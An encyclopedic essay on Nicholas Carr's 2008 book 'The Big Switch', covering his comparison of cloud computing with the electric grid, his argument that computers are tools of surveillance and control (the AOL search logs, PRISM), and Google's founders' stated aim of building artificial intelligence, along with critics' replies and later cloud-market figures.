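# Nicholas Carr's "The Big Switch" (2008) and Google's artificial intelligence ambitions

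## The book and its argument that computing is becoming a utility

*The Big Switch: Rewiring the World, from Edison to Google* is a 2008 book by Nicholas Carr, an American writer on technology and business. Carr mainly argues that computing is changing as electricity did a century earlier. Companies and households that once ran their own machines will buy computing over a network from large central plants shared by many customers. Carr called this utility computing, but it became better known as cloud computing, in which customers rent storage, software and processing over the Internet. He also drew several darker conclusions about the control such a system gives companies and governments and its effect on users' minds. The book ends with Google, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hoped to build artificial intelligence and connect it to the human brain.

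Carr is a former executive editor of the *Harvard Business Review*, and by 2008 he was unpopular with the computer industry. His 2003 article "IT Doesn't Matter" argued that information technology had become so cheap and standard that owning it no longer gave a company an edge over its rivals and was just another cost to keep down. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called this "hogwash", according to MIT Technology Review's *The Digital Utility* (2008). *The Big Switch* goes further and argues that if companies all buy much the same machines and run much the same software, they have little reason to keep their own.

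Masters of Media's *Book Review* (2008) summarises the book's two halves. "One Machine" compares the growth of the electric grid with that of networked computing, and "Living in the Cloud" deals with the consequences. Carr links the two through the World Wide Computer, his term for the Internet's connected machines and data regarded as a single computer that people can program. A PC, a phone or a game console becomes a terminal for it. The 2013 edition of *The Big Switch* adds an afterword on the cloud's later history. According to *Big Switch*, Carr's blog post on the new edition, the afterword opens with a night in June 2012 when Netflix films froze and Instagram stopped working across the United States.

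### How electricity became a utility

Carr begins his history in *The Big Switch* with a waterwheel that Henry Burden built around 1836 to drive his ironworks on the Hudson River near Troy, New York. The wheel was 62 feet in diameter and 22 feet wide, and was probably among the largest ever made (Leadership Reverie, 2025). It turned for fifty years. By the early twentieth century it was rusting among the weeds, because manufacturers could run their machines on current from distant power stations.

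"The End of Corporate Computing", the 2005 article that inspired the book, explains why factories once generated their own electricity. Carr reprinted it ten years later on his blog, Rough Type. The first commercial power stations, around 1880, sent out direct current, which could travel only about a mile. Their small coal-fired dynamos made expensive power, and customers used it mostly for lighting. A large factory had to buy its own generators and hire engineers to run them. By 1902 the United States had 50,000 private generating plants and 3,600 utility stations, and in 1907 factories still produced about 60 percent of the country's electricity.

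Several inventions then changed the economics. Large turbines made power cheaper per unit. Alternating current carried it over long distances, so plants no longer had to be near their customers. Converters let old equipment work with the new system, and new motors let factories run their machines on alternating current. Samuel Insull, once Thomas Edison's most trusted adviser, saw the opportunity. In 1892 he took charge of a small Chicago producer with 5,000 customers, and he later installed enormous generators there and began persuading factories to shut down their own.

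Insull could undercut the factories partly because a large plant makes each unit of electricity more cheaply than a small one. His customers also wanted power at different hours. A generator costs about as much to own whether it runs for two hours a day or twenty, so he could spread that cost over more units. Insull also introduced meters and variable prices, which let him cut rates for big users and even out demand further. Lower prices brought in more customers, which reduced his cost per unit again. Utilities' share of American electricity production rose from 40 percent in 1907 to 70 percent in 1920 and 80 percent in 1930.

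### The same steps in computing

Carr compares the company computer room to the private dynamo. It stands idle for much the same reason, since each company builds for its busiest hour. His 2005 article cites a study of six corporate data centres (buildings full of networked computers that serve remote users) in which most of the 1,000 servers used only 10 to 35 percent of their processing power. IBM put the figure for desktop computers at 5 percent. In Xconomy's *IT Matters*, the interviewer gave the book's estimate as 20 percent, and Carr added that companies had sized each application and each machine for its own peak. Dempsey's *The big switch* quotes a passage in which Carr says that most of the trillions of dollars companies had spent on information technology had gone to waste.

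In Carr's analogy, the fibre-optic Internet corresponds to alternating current because it makes the location of the equipment unimportant to the user. Three kinds of software correspond to the electrical converters: virtualization, which lets a program written for one kind of machine run on another; grid computing, which makes many machines act as one; and web services, which give programs standard ways to connect. The data centres of companies such as Google and Amazon correspond to the central power stations. By 2008 Amazon was already renting out processing power, as well as storage at a few cents per gigabyte.

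A hypothetical example shows how sharing can reduce the number of servers companies need. Suppose four companies each need 100 servers for four hours a day and 4 servers for the other twenty. Each has to own 100 but uses 20 on average, so together they own 400 and use 80. If they share one data centre and their busy periods fall at different times of day, they need at most 112 servers, with 100 for the busy company and 4 for each of the others. They can do the same work with 72 percent fewer machines, and average use rises from 20 percent to about 71 percent. If two of the busy periods coincide, they need 208 servers, and if all four coincide, they need all 400.

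The saving therefore depends on having varied customers, which favours the largest suppliers. Slee (2008) observes, in a review also titled *The Big Switch*, that Google's load evens out across users in different time zones with different needs. The book quotes an analyst's estimate that Google could do a computing task for a tenth of what it would cost a typical company.

But a company can get part of this saving without renting anything, because virtualization lets applications that peak at different times share one physical machine. Slee thought the switch to utility computing might therefore be incomplete. Carr said in the Xconomy interview that big companies would start this way, in effect running their own utility, and that the line between private and public systems would blur as work moved to wherever there was spare capacity.

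Carr thought computing was in one respect better suited to central supply than electricity had been. A power station can only generate electricity, and the motors and lamps that use it have to be where the customer is. A computing supplier can also run the software, so the customer needs little more than a screen, a keyboard and a connection.

### Cost and choice

Carr's argument assumes that the cheaper arrangement wins, and he defends that assumption against Lewis Mumford, the American critic of technology. In *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), Mumford argued against the idea that technological progress determines the course of history. Carr calls Mumford's case eloquent but rejects it. He thinks the invention itself matters less than its effect on the cost of producing and consuming things. In a competitive market, he argues, efficient methods replace inefficient ones because firms that keep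 using expensive methods lose to rivals that don't. He writes that "personal choice has little to do with" the resulting "technological imperative."

Carr's claim is about societies and leaves individuals some choice. He told Xconomy that he was almost certain some people would rebel against connectivity and move off the grid, but he did not think this would reverse the broader shift. Times Higher Education's review, *The Big Switch* (2008), still found the technical forecast "relatively deterministic".

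The history of electricity supports Carr on adoption, since cheap central power displaced the factory dynamo within a few decades. It supports him less well on what came next, because competition did not settle how much power the new utilities would have over their customers. As Carr recounts in his own 2005 article, the American government feared a private monopoly over a critical resource and placed restrictions on the industry. That was a political choice, which Mumford's side of the argument allows for. Cost could likewise move computing into central plants without determining who sets the terms on which they operate.

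### Where the analogy strains

Carr acknowledged that the comparison with electricity was inexact, writing in 2005 that information, as a commodity, has little in common with electric current. Platformonomics' *Book Review* (2008), by Charles Fitzgerald, raises several objections based on such differences. Pieces of information are not interchangeable the way units of current are. A web search runs in a distant data centre, but the user's own device still does some of the processing. Distance also still matters to suppliers, who put data centres near cheap power and near their customers. And electricity generation never had anything like Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every eighteen months. If a processor's replacement will soon cost half as much, leaving the processor idle is much less expensive than leaving a generator idle.

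These points mainly concern how much computing stays local, and Fitzgerald accepts the broad trend towards the cloud. But they suggest that "terminal" was the wrong word for what the PC was becoming.

The analogy is also little help to a manager who has to decide what to rent and what to keep. A small manufacturer has no reason to write its own payroll system, but a bank may believe that its risk models set it apart. Slee raises the same difficulty about the heavily customised programs that many large companies depend on. "IT Doesn't Matter" implies that a company should rent whatever its rivals also have. This rule does not settle much, because the bank could keep its models secret and still run them on rented machines. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Finishing Off IT*, a reply to Carr's 2005 article, pointed to companies that were taking essential functions back from outside suppliers.

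Writing in New Left Review in 2012, Rob Lucas compared how electricity and Internet companies earn their money. Electricity companies sell electricity, but most big Internet companies, he observed, gave their services away, either to capture a market before charging for it or in exchange for data that helped them sell advertising. The processing and storage that Amazon rented out were among the few exceptions.

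Lucas also thought that Carr conflated standardised hardware with shared infrastructure. Computer hardware becomes cheap and standard through ordinary industrial progress, as microwave ovens do. A telephone network is shared in a stronger sense, because a network that only one company uses is not infrastructure. Google's data centres fit neither description well, since Google builds them with secret methods that competitors could hardly copy. Software also tends towards monopoly, because it costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to copy, so one company can supply the whole market. This seems to me the most useful of the criticisms, because it explains why a few companies might control central computing even where machines are cheap.

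Carr came close to the same view in 2015, when a reader of Rough Type argued that solar panels were decentralising electricity supply and that computing would follow. Carr doubted it, replying that current is the same whether it comes from a coal plant or a rooftop, but information gains value when people can exchange it easily. Whoever stores it centrally can also study customers' behaviour and make it hard for them to leave. If he is right, computing could stay centralised for longer than electricity supply.

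### The forecast and the record

CIO Insight's *Nicholas Carr* quotes Carr's line "The grid wins". He was more careful in the Xconomy interview, where he predicted that consumers and small firms would move to utility computing quickly, but that large companies would run a hybrid for the next 10 to 20 years, renting basic services while keeping their own data centres.

The hybrid period is still going on. In 2025 the cloud ran 36 percent of computing workloads and companies' own premises ran the same share, according to an analyst cited in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*. The cloud had therefore only just caught up with companies' own premises seventeen years after the book. Electricity changed faster. Factories still made most of the country's power in 1907, but utilities produced 70 percent of it by 1920. Carr was right about the direction of change,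 though his qualified prediction of a hybrid period was more accurate than his slogan.

Carr also admitted that he did not know whether computing would end up being run by four companies or by many smaller ones linked by strong standards. So far the market is closer to the first outcome. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives Amazon 29 percent of spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. Together the three held 63 percent, up from 61 percent two years earlier.

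Demand for AI has since enlarged the market and changed the ranking of providers. Spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, over 50 percent more than a year earlier. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that Google gained three percentage points over the year and Amazon lost three, which would put them at about 16 and 26 percent. Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. According to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, CoreWeave, which rents out the specialised chips that AI needs, had already entered the top ten, two years after starting from almost nothing. So newcomers can still enter the market, at least if they have the money to build at this scale. But sales are only a rough guide to who owns the machines, because they leave out the computing that a company like Google does for itself.

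Carr expected wealth to concentrate along with computing. He argued that electrification had helped create the American middle class because factory work came to require less skill yet paid better, and larger firms needed office staff. He thought the computing grid would do the reverse. Software can replace labour on a broad scale, he told SEO Book's *Interview of Nicholas Carr on The Big Switch, Blogging, & the Internet*, "without creating large new pools of attractive jobs". Google's main data centre in Oregon employed only about 200 people, and sites such as YouTube got their material free from their users. Lucas repeats the book's figures for American publishing and broadcasting, where jobs fell 13 percent between 2001 and 2007, while Web-related employment fell 29 percent. The Web figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the count begins just after the dot-com bubble burst. Fitzgerald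 objected that Carr's prediction about jobs was the Luddites' old fear, and that he gave no reason why it should come true this time. Carr did give a reason, though, arguing that computers can also do much of the clerical work that earlier machines had created. The employment evidence of 2026 is still too mixed to settle the question.

### Intelligence on a meter

The comparison with electricity now extends from computing to AI itself. At an infrastructure conference in March 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a future in which "intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water", and people buy it from his company on a meter. Dellinger (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, points out that AI companies already sell their product by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. 李's *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*, in Chinese, reports a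 talk at Stanford in which Altman said that the early power companies had sold people light at night because few people knew what electricity was for. He also expected users to stop caring which chip or data centre served them, which applies Carr's point about alternating current to AI. Carr does not appear to have responded.

Metered AI partly weakens Lucas's objection, since a company that charges by the token earns its money from what it supplies. The growth of Amazon's cloud division also weakens the objection. The division was an $8 billion business when Carr looked back in 2015, and Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*, puts its revenue at $46 billion for a single quarter of 2026.

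Fitzgerald's point about interchangeable units still stands, because a token from a better model is worth more than one from a worse model, whereas a kilowatt-hour does the same work whoever generates it. Supply is another difficulty, since Altman expects demand for computing to keep exceeding the available hardware. He also wants intelligence to be "too cheap to meter", a phrase he borrowed from the energy industry while conceding that it had not worked out there.

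One of Carr's readers argued in 2015 that electricity companies had received a guaranteed return on their capital as part of a bargain with the state, and that Amazon had no such bargain. Altman has said the government will end up as "the insurer of last resort" because of the likely size of AI's economic impact, though OpenAI's executives later backed away from the suggestion that OpenAI was too big to fail. Dellinger interprets the word "utility" as a request for subsidy. Electric utilities also accepted heavy regulation, and Fitzgerald noted in 2008 that Carr said surprisingly little about whether computing should expect the same.

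## Computers as tools of surveillance and control

Unlike an electricity meter, which records how much current a household uses, a search engine records what people want to know, and the company that runs it also decides what they see in reply. Carr makes his main case about the power that centralized computing gives companies and governments in "A Spider's Web", the tenth chapter of *The Big Switch*. He calls the computer a technology of control, meaning that its main use is to monitor and steer what people do.

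Carr accepts that the Internet lets people publish their views and find others who share them. In *Disruption and control*, a 2013 Rough Type essay he adapted from the chapter, he says computers give individuals enormous power but give even more to institutions "whose business it is to control individuals". His argument is largely historical and starts well before the computer.

### The Control Revolution

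Carr begins with the claim that any system, from an amoeba to a nation, sustains itself by taking in matter and energy, and needs information to control what happens to them. To exercise this control, the system has to measure its present state against its target state. It also has to send out instructions and get back reports on the results. Carr thinks the same description fits the release of a hormone, the expansion of a factory and the launch of a missile.

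Carr takes this framework from James Beniger, an American communications scholar. In *The Control Revolution*, Beniger (1986) asked why information had become so important to rich economies, and why only recently. His answer starts with steam power. Earlier economies had run at roughly the speed of people and draft animals. Steam made production and transport much faster, but methods of handling information lagged behind. Beniger calls the result a crisis of control, and describes fatal train wrecks and freight cars that went missing for months at a time. The Control Revolution is his name for the growth of information processing that later let institutions manage an industrial economy.

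Carr retells this history from the manager's side. Business owners who could once watch their whole operation now relied on reports that arrived too slowly to act on. The telegraph and standard time zones helped, but Carr thinks the most important new technology was bureaucracy, which he treats as a way of organising people to process information.

Carr uses the United States census to show that even bureaucracies fell behind. By his count, the census grew from five subjects in 1870 to 215 in 1880. Officials were still tabulating the 1880 results in 1887, when they had to start preparing for the next census. Herman Hollerith, who had worked on the 1880 count, invented a machine that tabulated information from punched cards. He expected large companies to want it too, and his company later became IBM.

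This part of the argument is hard to dispute, partly because Beniger uses "control" so broadly. He would say that a railway controls its freight cars and a cell controls its chemistry. Carr shifts to a narrower sense, in which institutions control people, without giving a separate argument for doing so. A country might need computers to keep its trains from colliding but not use them to manage its citizens.

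### Whether origins settle later use

Carr next claims that most major advances in computing were driven by the need of commercial and government bureaucrats, often in the military, for greater control. He argues that a computer is itself structured like a bureaucracy, since it gathers information through its input devices, keeps files, imposes rules through its programs and sends out instructions. He cites "Man-Computer Symbiosis", a 1960 paper by the Internet pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, and concludes that a person who uses a computer becomes part of the control mechanism.

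Beniger gives Carr only limited support. He calls computers "merely the latest installment" of the Control Revolution, but most of his evidence comes from before they existed. In a 1995 review of Beniger's book, also titled *The Control Revolution*, Shalizi admired the history but complained that the book had very little on the military and did not discuss computerisation in detail, two subjects Carr's claim depends on.

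Even if Carr is right about where computers came from, it's unclear how much their origins shape their later uses. In his Salon review, *Trapped in the grid* (2008), Scott Rosenberg pointed out that people invented counting and writing to manage grain stores, and later used them for particle physics and *Hamlet*. Carr wrote that "inventions are routinely deployed in ways their creators neither intend nor sanction" (quoted in Goodreads' *The Big Switch Quotes*). He was defending inventors against blame for misuse, but the remark also applies to the punch-card tabulator.

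There is also a technical reason to doubt that origins matter much for computers. Lucas notes in *The Critical Net Critic*, his 2012 essay on Carr, that any true computer can in principle run a program written for any other. A machine designed for payroll can therefore also run a program for encrypting letters. Lucas thinks writing about technology as a force in itself hides the more important question of who owns it.

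Carr makes a better argument in an interview with *Wired*, quoted in *QOTD* (Dempsey, 2008). He said that computers are technologies of liberation as well as control, but that control will prevail as systems become more centralised, personal data more exposed and data-mining software more sophisticated. In his words, "If you're looking to monitor and manipulate people, you couldn't design a better machine." This argument depends on where the data is and who can analyse it, not on Hollerith's motives.

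### The office PC and the Web

Carr acknowledges that computers have sometimes weakened central control, but he argues that the effect doesn't last. His main example is the office PC. In the 1980s employees began buying PCs with their own money and putting them on their desks. They could choose their own programs and keep their own files, which made it harder for managers to follow and direct their work. Paul Ceruzzi, a historian of computing, wrote that executives and their IT managers saw the machines as "a Biblical plague".

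Companies responded with client-server systems, which connected the PCs to a central store of data and software. They could then restrict who saw which files and limit employees to approved programs. In *A spider's web*, Rough Type's 2008 excerpt from the chapter, Carr says that networked PCs let companies monitor and guide their employees more tightly than ever. According to Ceruzzi, most office workers hardly noticed how far this was from the original idea of a personal computer.

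Carr thinks the Web followed the same course. In 1996 the writer John Perry Barlow told the world's governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather", but governments and companies soon began to reassert themselves. *Book Review/The Big Switch*, a chapter-by-chapter summary, lists some examples from the chapter "A Spider's Web". Yahoo and Google had complied with government demands for control in China, where the state treated the Web as a new channel for propaganda, and employers were learning far more about their staff through BlackBerry phones.

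Carr's explanation again comes from Beniger, who thought that information processing needs controlling, so each new layer of technology needs another to control it. But two episodes are not much evidence for a general rule. The PC example also comes from the workplace, where employers already had authority over their staff and could decide what went on employees' desks, while nobody had comparable authority over a PC at home.

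One might also object that people have always sought power, and that others have always tried, sometimes successfully, to break that power when it was misused. If so, the pattern Carr describes isn't specific to computers, and he needs to show that computers help one side more than the other. Adam Thierer, who reviewed the book for the Technology Liberation Front in 2008, thought they helped the public more. He agreed that the Internet gives governments new tools, but noted that governments had once been able to control the media completely, while citizens now had many more ways to answer or avoid official propaganda.

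Rosenberg thought Carr's examples cancelled each other out. Carr calls the Internet "a godsend for terrorists", who can hide their plots on it, and a few pages later he expects governments to use it to perfect surveillance. Both could be true, though. A plotter who takes precautions may escape notice, while ordinary users, who take none, are easy to follow. Surveillance would then work worst against the people it is supposed to catch, a concern that Rosenberg's objection doesn't answer.

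### Control without a centre

Carr argues that Barlow was wrong to treat a technical feature of the Internet, its lack of a central clearing house, as a guarantee of political freedom. The Internet's designers left one out so that the network would keep working if any part failed. Carr compares a company's network to a railway, with scheduled and monitored traffic, and the Internet to a system of highways.

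Carr draws on Alexander Galloway, a media scholar at New York University, for the claim that such a network can still be controlled. Computers on the Internet have to follow common protocols, the technical rules for making connections and passing data. In *Protocol*, Galloway (2004) argues that the controlling power lies in these rules, because they make it possible to connect and disconnect machines. He accepts that the protocols are hostile to hierarchy, but still thinks that "the founding principle of the Net is control, not freedom".

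P2P Foundation's *Protological Control* objects that the Internet's basic protocol, TCP/IP, threatens social control because it gives users so much control. It compares blaming protocols in general to watching someone die of poison and concluding that liquids are poisonous. The objection seems right about the basic rules for addressing and delivering data, which carry a dissident's message as readily as a minister's. The rules Galloway describes determine how machines can communicate, but a further argument is needed to show that they control what people do.

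Carr also argues that as separate web pages merge into the World Wide Computer, someone can use software to search other people's records from anywhere and act on the results. He adds that such control is harder to detect than control in the physical world, and that it is harder to tell who is exercising it. If a bank manager turns down a loan in person, the customer knows that it happened and whom to complain to, but if a program stops showing that customer the bank's cheaper loans, the customer may never learn that they existed.

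Control through computers depends much less on protocols than on who holds the data. Geert Lovink, a Dutch media theorist, found no comprehensive theory of control in the book, but agreed that putting data centres in a few hands would give their owners unprecedented power over users. He saw this as a departure from the Internet's decentralised nature. Galloway, by contrast, thinks control was part of the Internet from the start. Carr uses Galloway's theory, but his own fears about central computing fit Lovink's explanation better.

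### The AOL search logs

The chapter's best-known case of exposed personal data began in the summer of 2006, when the Internet provider America Online (AOL) released a log of every search that more than half a million members had made over three months. AOL wanted to help researchers improve search engines, and it replaced members' names with numbers to protect their privacy.

In *Carr Responds to Dyson*, Carr (2013) recalls that AOL listed Thelma Arnold's searches under the number 4417749, but two *New York Times* reporters needed only a few hours to work out her name and address from the searches. When they found her and showed her the log, she said, "My goodness, it's my whole personal life."

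Replacing names with numbers in a search log offers little protection because people search for things connected to their own lives, and each search narrows down who they could be. Suppose someone looks for plumbers in a town of 10,000 people and also looks up several relatives with the same surname, which one resident in 500 has. About 20 people fit both clues. If the log also shows a hobby that one person in 20 shares, only about one candidate is left, even though none of the searches would identify anyone on its own.

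The AOL case is strong evidence that companies hold revealing data even when they think they have made it anonymous. It is weaker evidence of control, because Carr defines control as requiring both measurement and instructions that change what happens next, and nobody used the log to change what Arnold did. Carr expected companies to take that further step, and the chapter mentions researchers who scan people's brains to learn how they decide what to buy. This research shows that companies would like to influence their customers, but it doesn't show how well they can.

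Carr concludes that most people will tolerate the arrangement. "We accept greater control in return for greater convenience," he writes, adding that people are not unhappy inside the spider's web. That is plausible for people who know what a free service records and use it anyway. But Carr also argues in the same chapter that people are largely unaware of how much they give away with each click, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Arnold could hardly have agreed to a trade whose terms surprised her. AOL had also assured members in its user agreement that their privacy was safe.

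### PRISM

Shortly after Carr posted his adapted chapter in 2013, newspapers revealed PRISM, a secret programme through which the US National Security Agency (NSA) obtained data from large Internet companies, including Google, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. Carr added an epilogue that presents PRISM as another turn of the Control Revolution. In his account, a flood of unregulated information had disrupted the government's control, and new technology had restored it at a higher level.

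The press reports he quotes support this reading. The volume of Internet traffic had once seemed too great for the NSA to handle. Herbert Lin, a computing expert at the National Research Council, told the *New York Times* that five years earlier he would have said the agency could not monitor a significant amount of it, but by 2013 he thought it was getting close to doing so. The *Wall Street Journal* attributed the change to programs developed on the West Coast, such as Hadoop, that had made large-scale analysis cheap.

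PRISM therefore supports Carr's claim that institutions regain control after a technology weakens it. It also supports his claim that control over a network is hard to detect, since the public learned of the programme only when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it. It does not support the argument from origins because, as Carr observed in his reply to Dyson, the agency was using infrastructure that Internet companies had built to monitor people for business purposes. The government had found a new use for it, much as Rosenberg's example of writing would suggest, although this time the new use increased surveillance.

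The Snowden documents also raise a separate issue, which is how much work it takes to analyse the records. When officials can collect more than they can read, most people have some protection because nobody has time to look at their records. Hadoop reduced that protection, and language models reduce it further because they can read and summarise ordinary writing. The reporters who identified Arnold spent hours on one member. Software that could do the same work automatically would make it feasible to identify the rest of the half million.

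Collecting data is only part of control. In an essay on the NSA, the historian George Dyson warned that a government able to decipher people's thoughts automatically might go on to control them automatically. In his reply, Carr describes that path as logical but not inevitable. He mentions drone strikes as an extreme way to punish intentions, and imagines subtler ways to nudge people away from suspicious ideas. PRISM showed that the government could get the information such methods would need, but not that it was using those methods.

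### What the law can change

Reed Hundt, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 1993 to 1997, thought Carr had left politics out. In *Grid to the Twenty-First Century*, Hundt took the comparison with electricity further than Carr did, and expected governments to own or tightly regulate data centres as they had the electric utilities. He was most certain about China, but expected even the United States to act eventually. He thought the companies would make this easier by asking governments for favours. Hundt also rejected the idea that suppliers of technology are protected because technology is amoral, since governments had held tobacco companies responsible for the product itself.

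This is a good answer to the suggestion that nothing can be done, but a weaker one to the fear of surveillance, because the state is one of the two powers that worry Carr. A government that owns or regulates data centres may restrain the companies that run them, but it may also gain easier access to the data they hold. Hundt's own example of China shows this problem, which he partly recognised when he wrote that the real question was whether the American people would have a say over the information. Lovink wondered whether data centres could be run as public utilities or cooperatives, which might give users that say, though he admitted that they would cost far more to build than a neighbourhood wireless network.

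In 2015, two years after Snowden's disclosures, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The law left the records with the phone companies and required the agency to get a court's approval to obtain particular ones, but it did not end PRISM. Dyson had argued that making a secret programme public could benefit everyone, even if the programme continued. Carr wanted Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple to be equally open about what personal data they collected, how they used it and who else received it.

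## Google's stated goal of building artificial intelligence

Before 2008, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, said repeatedly that they wanted search to become artificial intelligence, and Carr took them seriously at the end of *The Big Switch*. When the Xconomy interviewer asked whether the idea was any more realistic than in 1968, the year the film *2001* introduced the talking computer HAL, Carr said it was. He thought Google meant it and that search gave the company the data, computers and money to attempt it. He did not expect the result to be a replica of human intelligence.

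### What the founders said

The earliest known statement of this goal is from an interview Larry Page gave at a London summit in 2000, which appears in Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*. Fortune (2025) dates the interview to October. "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google," Page said. He reasoned that a perfect search engine would understand everything on the Web and know exactly what the user wanted. It could answer almost any question, he said, because almost everything is on the Web, and that ability would make it intelligent. He added that Google was "nowhere near" this but could approach it in small steps.

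Page repeated the argument at Stanford on 1 May 2002, saying that search means being able to answer any question, "which means you can do basically anything". The transcript, Stanford eCorner's *Envisioning the Future for Google* (2002), is unclear at one point, but he seems to have called Google's mission "AI-complete", computer scientists' term for a problem that nobody can fully solve without solving AI itself. That summer Brin told the magazine *Red Herring* that a perfect search engine "would be the mind of God". The line also appeared in July in Simon Willison's Weblog's *The mind of God* (2002).

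In *Is Google Making Us Stupid?*, an essay for the *Atlantic*, Carr (2008) quotes Page's best-known remark, that the ultimate search engine is "something as smart as people—or smarter" and that Google works on search as a way to work on AI. Carr dates the remark only to "a speech a few years back", but Page had already stated the general aim by 2000. The phrase "or smarter" goes further than the London interview, in which Page imagined a machine that found and understood what people had already written. In a 2004 *Newsweek* interview, Brin also spoke of connecting the mind to an artificial brain smarter than a human one.

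The third remark in Carr's essay is from Page's lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in San Francisco on 16 February 2007. Carr writes that Page told the scientists Google was "really trying to build artificial intelligence". In *Google Founder* (jabo..., 2007), a listener's transcript posted a week later, Page says that "some people at Google" were trying to build it. *Larry Page Speaks About Marketing Great Ideas* (Google Operating System, 2007) includes the same qualification. Page also said that very few people were working on the problem, though he thought AI was closer than most people believed.

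Carr was right that Google's founders were serious about building artificial intelligence, since they had described much the same goal to several audiences over seven years. But his shortened quotation makes a research effort inside Google sound like the whole company's business.

### Books for a machine to read

Carr tells another story about Google's intentions near the end of "iGod", the last chapter of *The Big Switch*, in a passage that DLTJ, a library technology blog, quotes at length. (The founders' remarks in the *Atlantic* may overlap with the chapter too, since CBS News' *Google Makes Us Stupid* reports that some of the essay came directly from it.)

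George Dyson recounts in *Turing's Cathedral* (2005) that some Google engineers invited him to headquarters in October 2005 to mark sixty years since the mathematician John von Neumann proposed a digital computer. Google was then scanning the contents of major libraries, and publishers had sued to stop it. Dyson compared the company to a cathedral under construction, where everyone was carving a stone and some invisible architect made the stones fit. After his talk, one of his hosts told him that Google was scanning the books not for people but "to be read by an AI."

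Carr calls this host an engineer, both in the book and in an earlier Rough Type blog post, *Beyond Google and evil*. That is a reasonable guess given who had invited Dyson, but Dyson doesn't give the host's name or job title. On its own, the remark is weak evidence of a plan, because one employee said it in conversation and may have been joking or describing a private hope. The remark is more credible because Page had been saying similar things in public for five years.

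Dyson had his own reasons for taking Google's goal seriously. An ordinary computer program has to specify the exact memory location of each piece of data. The instructions in living cells, he wrote, instead apply to the next suitable molecule that comes along, wherever it is. A search engine also finds things by their content. Dyson thought that once Google had mapped the digital world in this way, other programs could act on what they found there without a programmer telling them where to look.

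Scanned books did become reading material for AI, though Google was not the only company to benefit. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), by Matteo Cargnelutti and colleagues at Harvard, describes a collection of 983,004 public-domain volumes, about 242 billion tokens of text, released for AI developers to use. Google had scanned the books from Harvard's library in a project that began in 2006. The release shows that the host's idea was practical, though not whether Google trained its own models on its scans.

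### Why a search company wanted AI

Page recalled in the London interview that, before Google, a search for "Stanford" returned random pages that mentioned the word. He and Brin improved on this by counting the links to each page and giving more weight to links from pages that were themselves well linked. This identifies pages that other people value, but it doesn't reveal what the user means. If someone types "jaguar won't start", matching words and counting links will find respected pages about jaguars, but to leave out those about the animal, the engine has to infer that the user's car has broken down.

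Craig Silverstein, Google's first employee, told the journalist John Battelle that search would eventually need human-level understanding. Battelle interviewed him for a book on search, and Battelle Media's *How Search Drove Generative AI* (2026) reprints the passage. The computer scientist Danny Hillis told Battelle that his own problem was understanding something, "not finding" it, and that a good search engine would guide a person towards understanding as a teacher does.

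Carr also saw a commercial motive. He told *Forbes* in January 2008 that Google's engine would have to learn to interpret language and what people were thinking. *Google Search to Know What You Think … and How* (Boulton, 2008) reports his further comment that the more human the engine became, the more money Google would make. Boulton assumed the money would come from better-targeted advertising. In the jaguar example, an engine that interprets the question correctly can also show an advertisement for a garage.

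Income from search advertising could pay for AI research on a scale, and for a length of time, that few other companies could have matched. Carr told Xconomy that Google had built a machine that "pumps out a huge amount of money" and spent much of it on computers. By Page's account, Google's search advertising income was $80 million in 2000. Fortune puts it at just under $200 billion for 2024.

Data gave Google less of an advantage than Carr's argument suggests. MacKenzie (2025), in *The Future of Search*, explains how a search engine learns from its users. If people click a link and come straight back to the results, for example, the page probably wasn't what they wanted. A rival with fewer users has fewer such clues. But developers train today's language models largely on text from the Internet, which other companies can collect too.

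The commercial motive also had a weakness that Carr does not seem to have considered. A machine that answers the question gives users less reason to click on anything, including advertisements. MacKenzie thinks chatbots could be a more serious threat to Google than its two American antitrust cases.

### Bray's objection

Tim Bray, a software developer who reviewed the book on his blog *ongoing* in February 2008, thought Carr had ignored decades of failure in AI research. He wrote that people could maybe replicate intelligence if they understood what it was and how it worked, but added, "We don't, so we can't." He expected that people would understand it someday.

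Bray's argument, as he states it, doesn't follow. He says understanding intelligence might be enough to reproduce it, but his conclusion requires that nobody can reproduce it without understanding it. Evolution is a counterexample, since it produced intelligent animals without any understanding.

His assumption was more reasonable for software that people write by hand, because a programmer can't write rules for a skill that nobody can describe. Cyc, a project led by the AI researcher Doug Lenat, tried to give software common sense this way, with hundreds of thousands of rules such as the one that valleys lie between hills or mountains. Battelle judged that this approach had failed and would probably keep failing. He expected search to become intelligent by drawing on what millions of people had already put on the Web.

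Machine learning, building software by training it on examples, avoided the problem. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI, contain billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a language model, developers give it a piece of text and have it predict the next word. Given "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too", an untrained model might guess "wide". If the original sentence continues with "tired", the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make "tired" more likely. It repeats this process over an enormous amount of text. To predict well, the model has to learn that "it" can refer to the animal, even though no programmer gave it a rule about pronouns.

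Developers need to understand the training procedure, but they don't need a theory of the skill it produces. Dyson made a similar point in 2005, when he wrote that it is easier to draw something that looks like a cat than to say what makes it look like one. So even if Bray is right that people don't understand intelligence, he could be wrong that they can't build it. A weaker version of his point still holds, because developers who don't fully understand how their models work find it harder to predict what the models will do.

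One could still deny that such systems are intelligent. In a paper with other researchers, the linguist Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, then co-head of Google's Ethical AI team, called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together bits of language without understanding them. Whether a model understands language depends partly on what "understand" means. But new mathematical proofs are strong evidence against the claim that models can only recombine what people have already worked out.

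### Computation and clever algorithms

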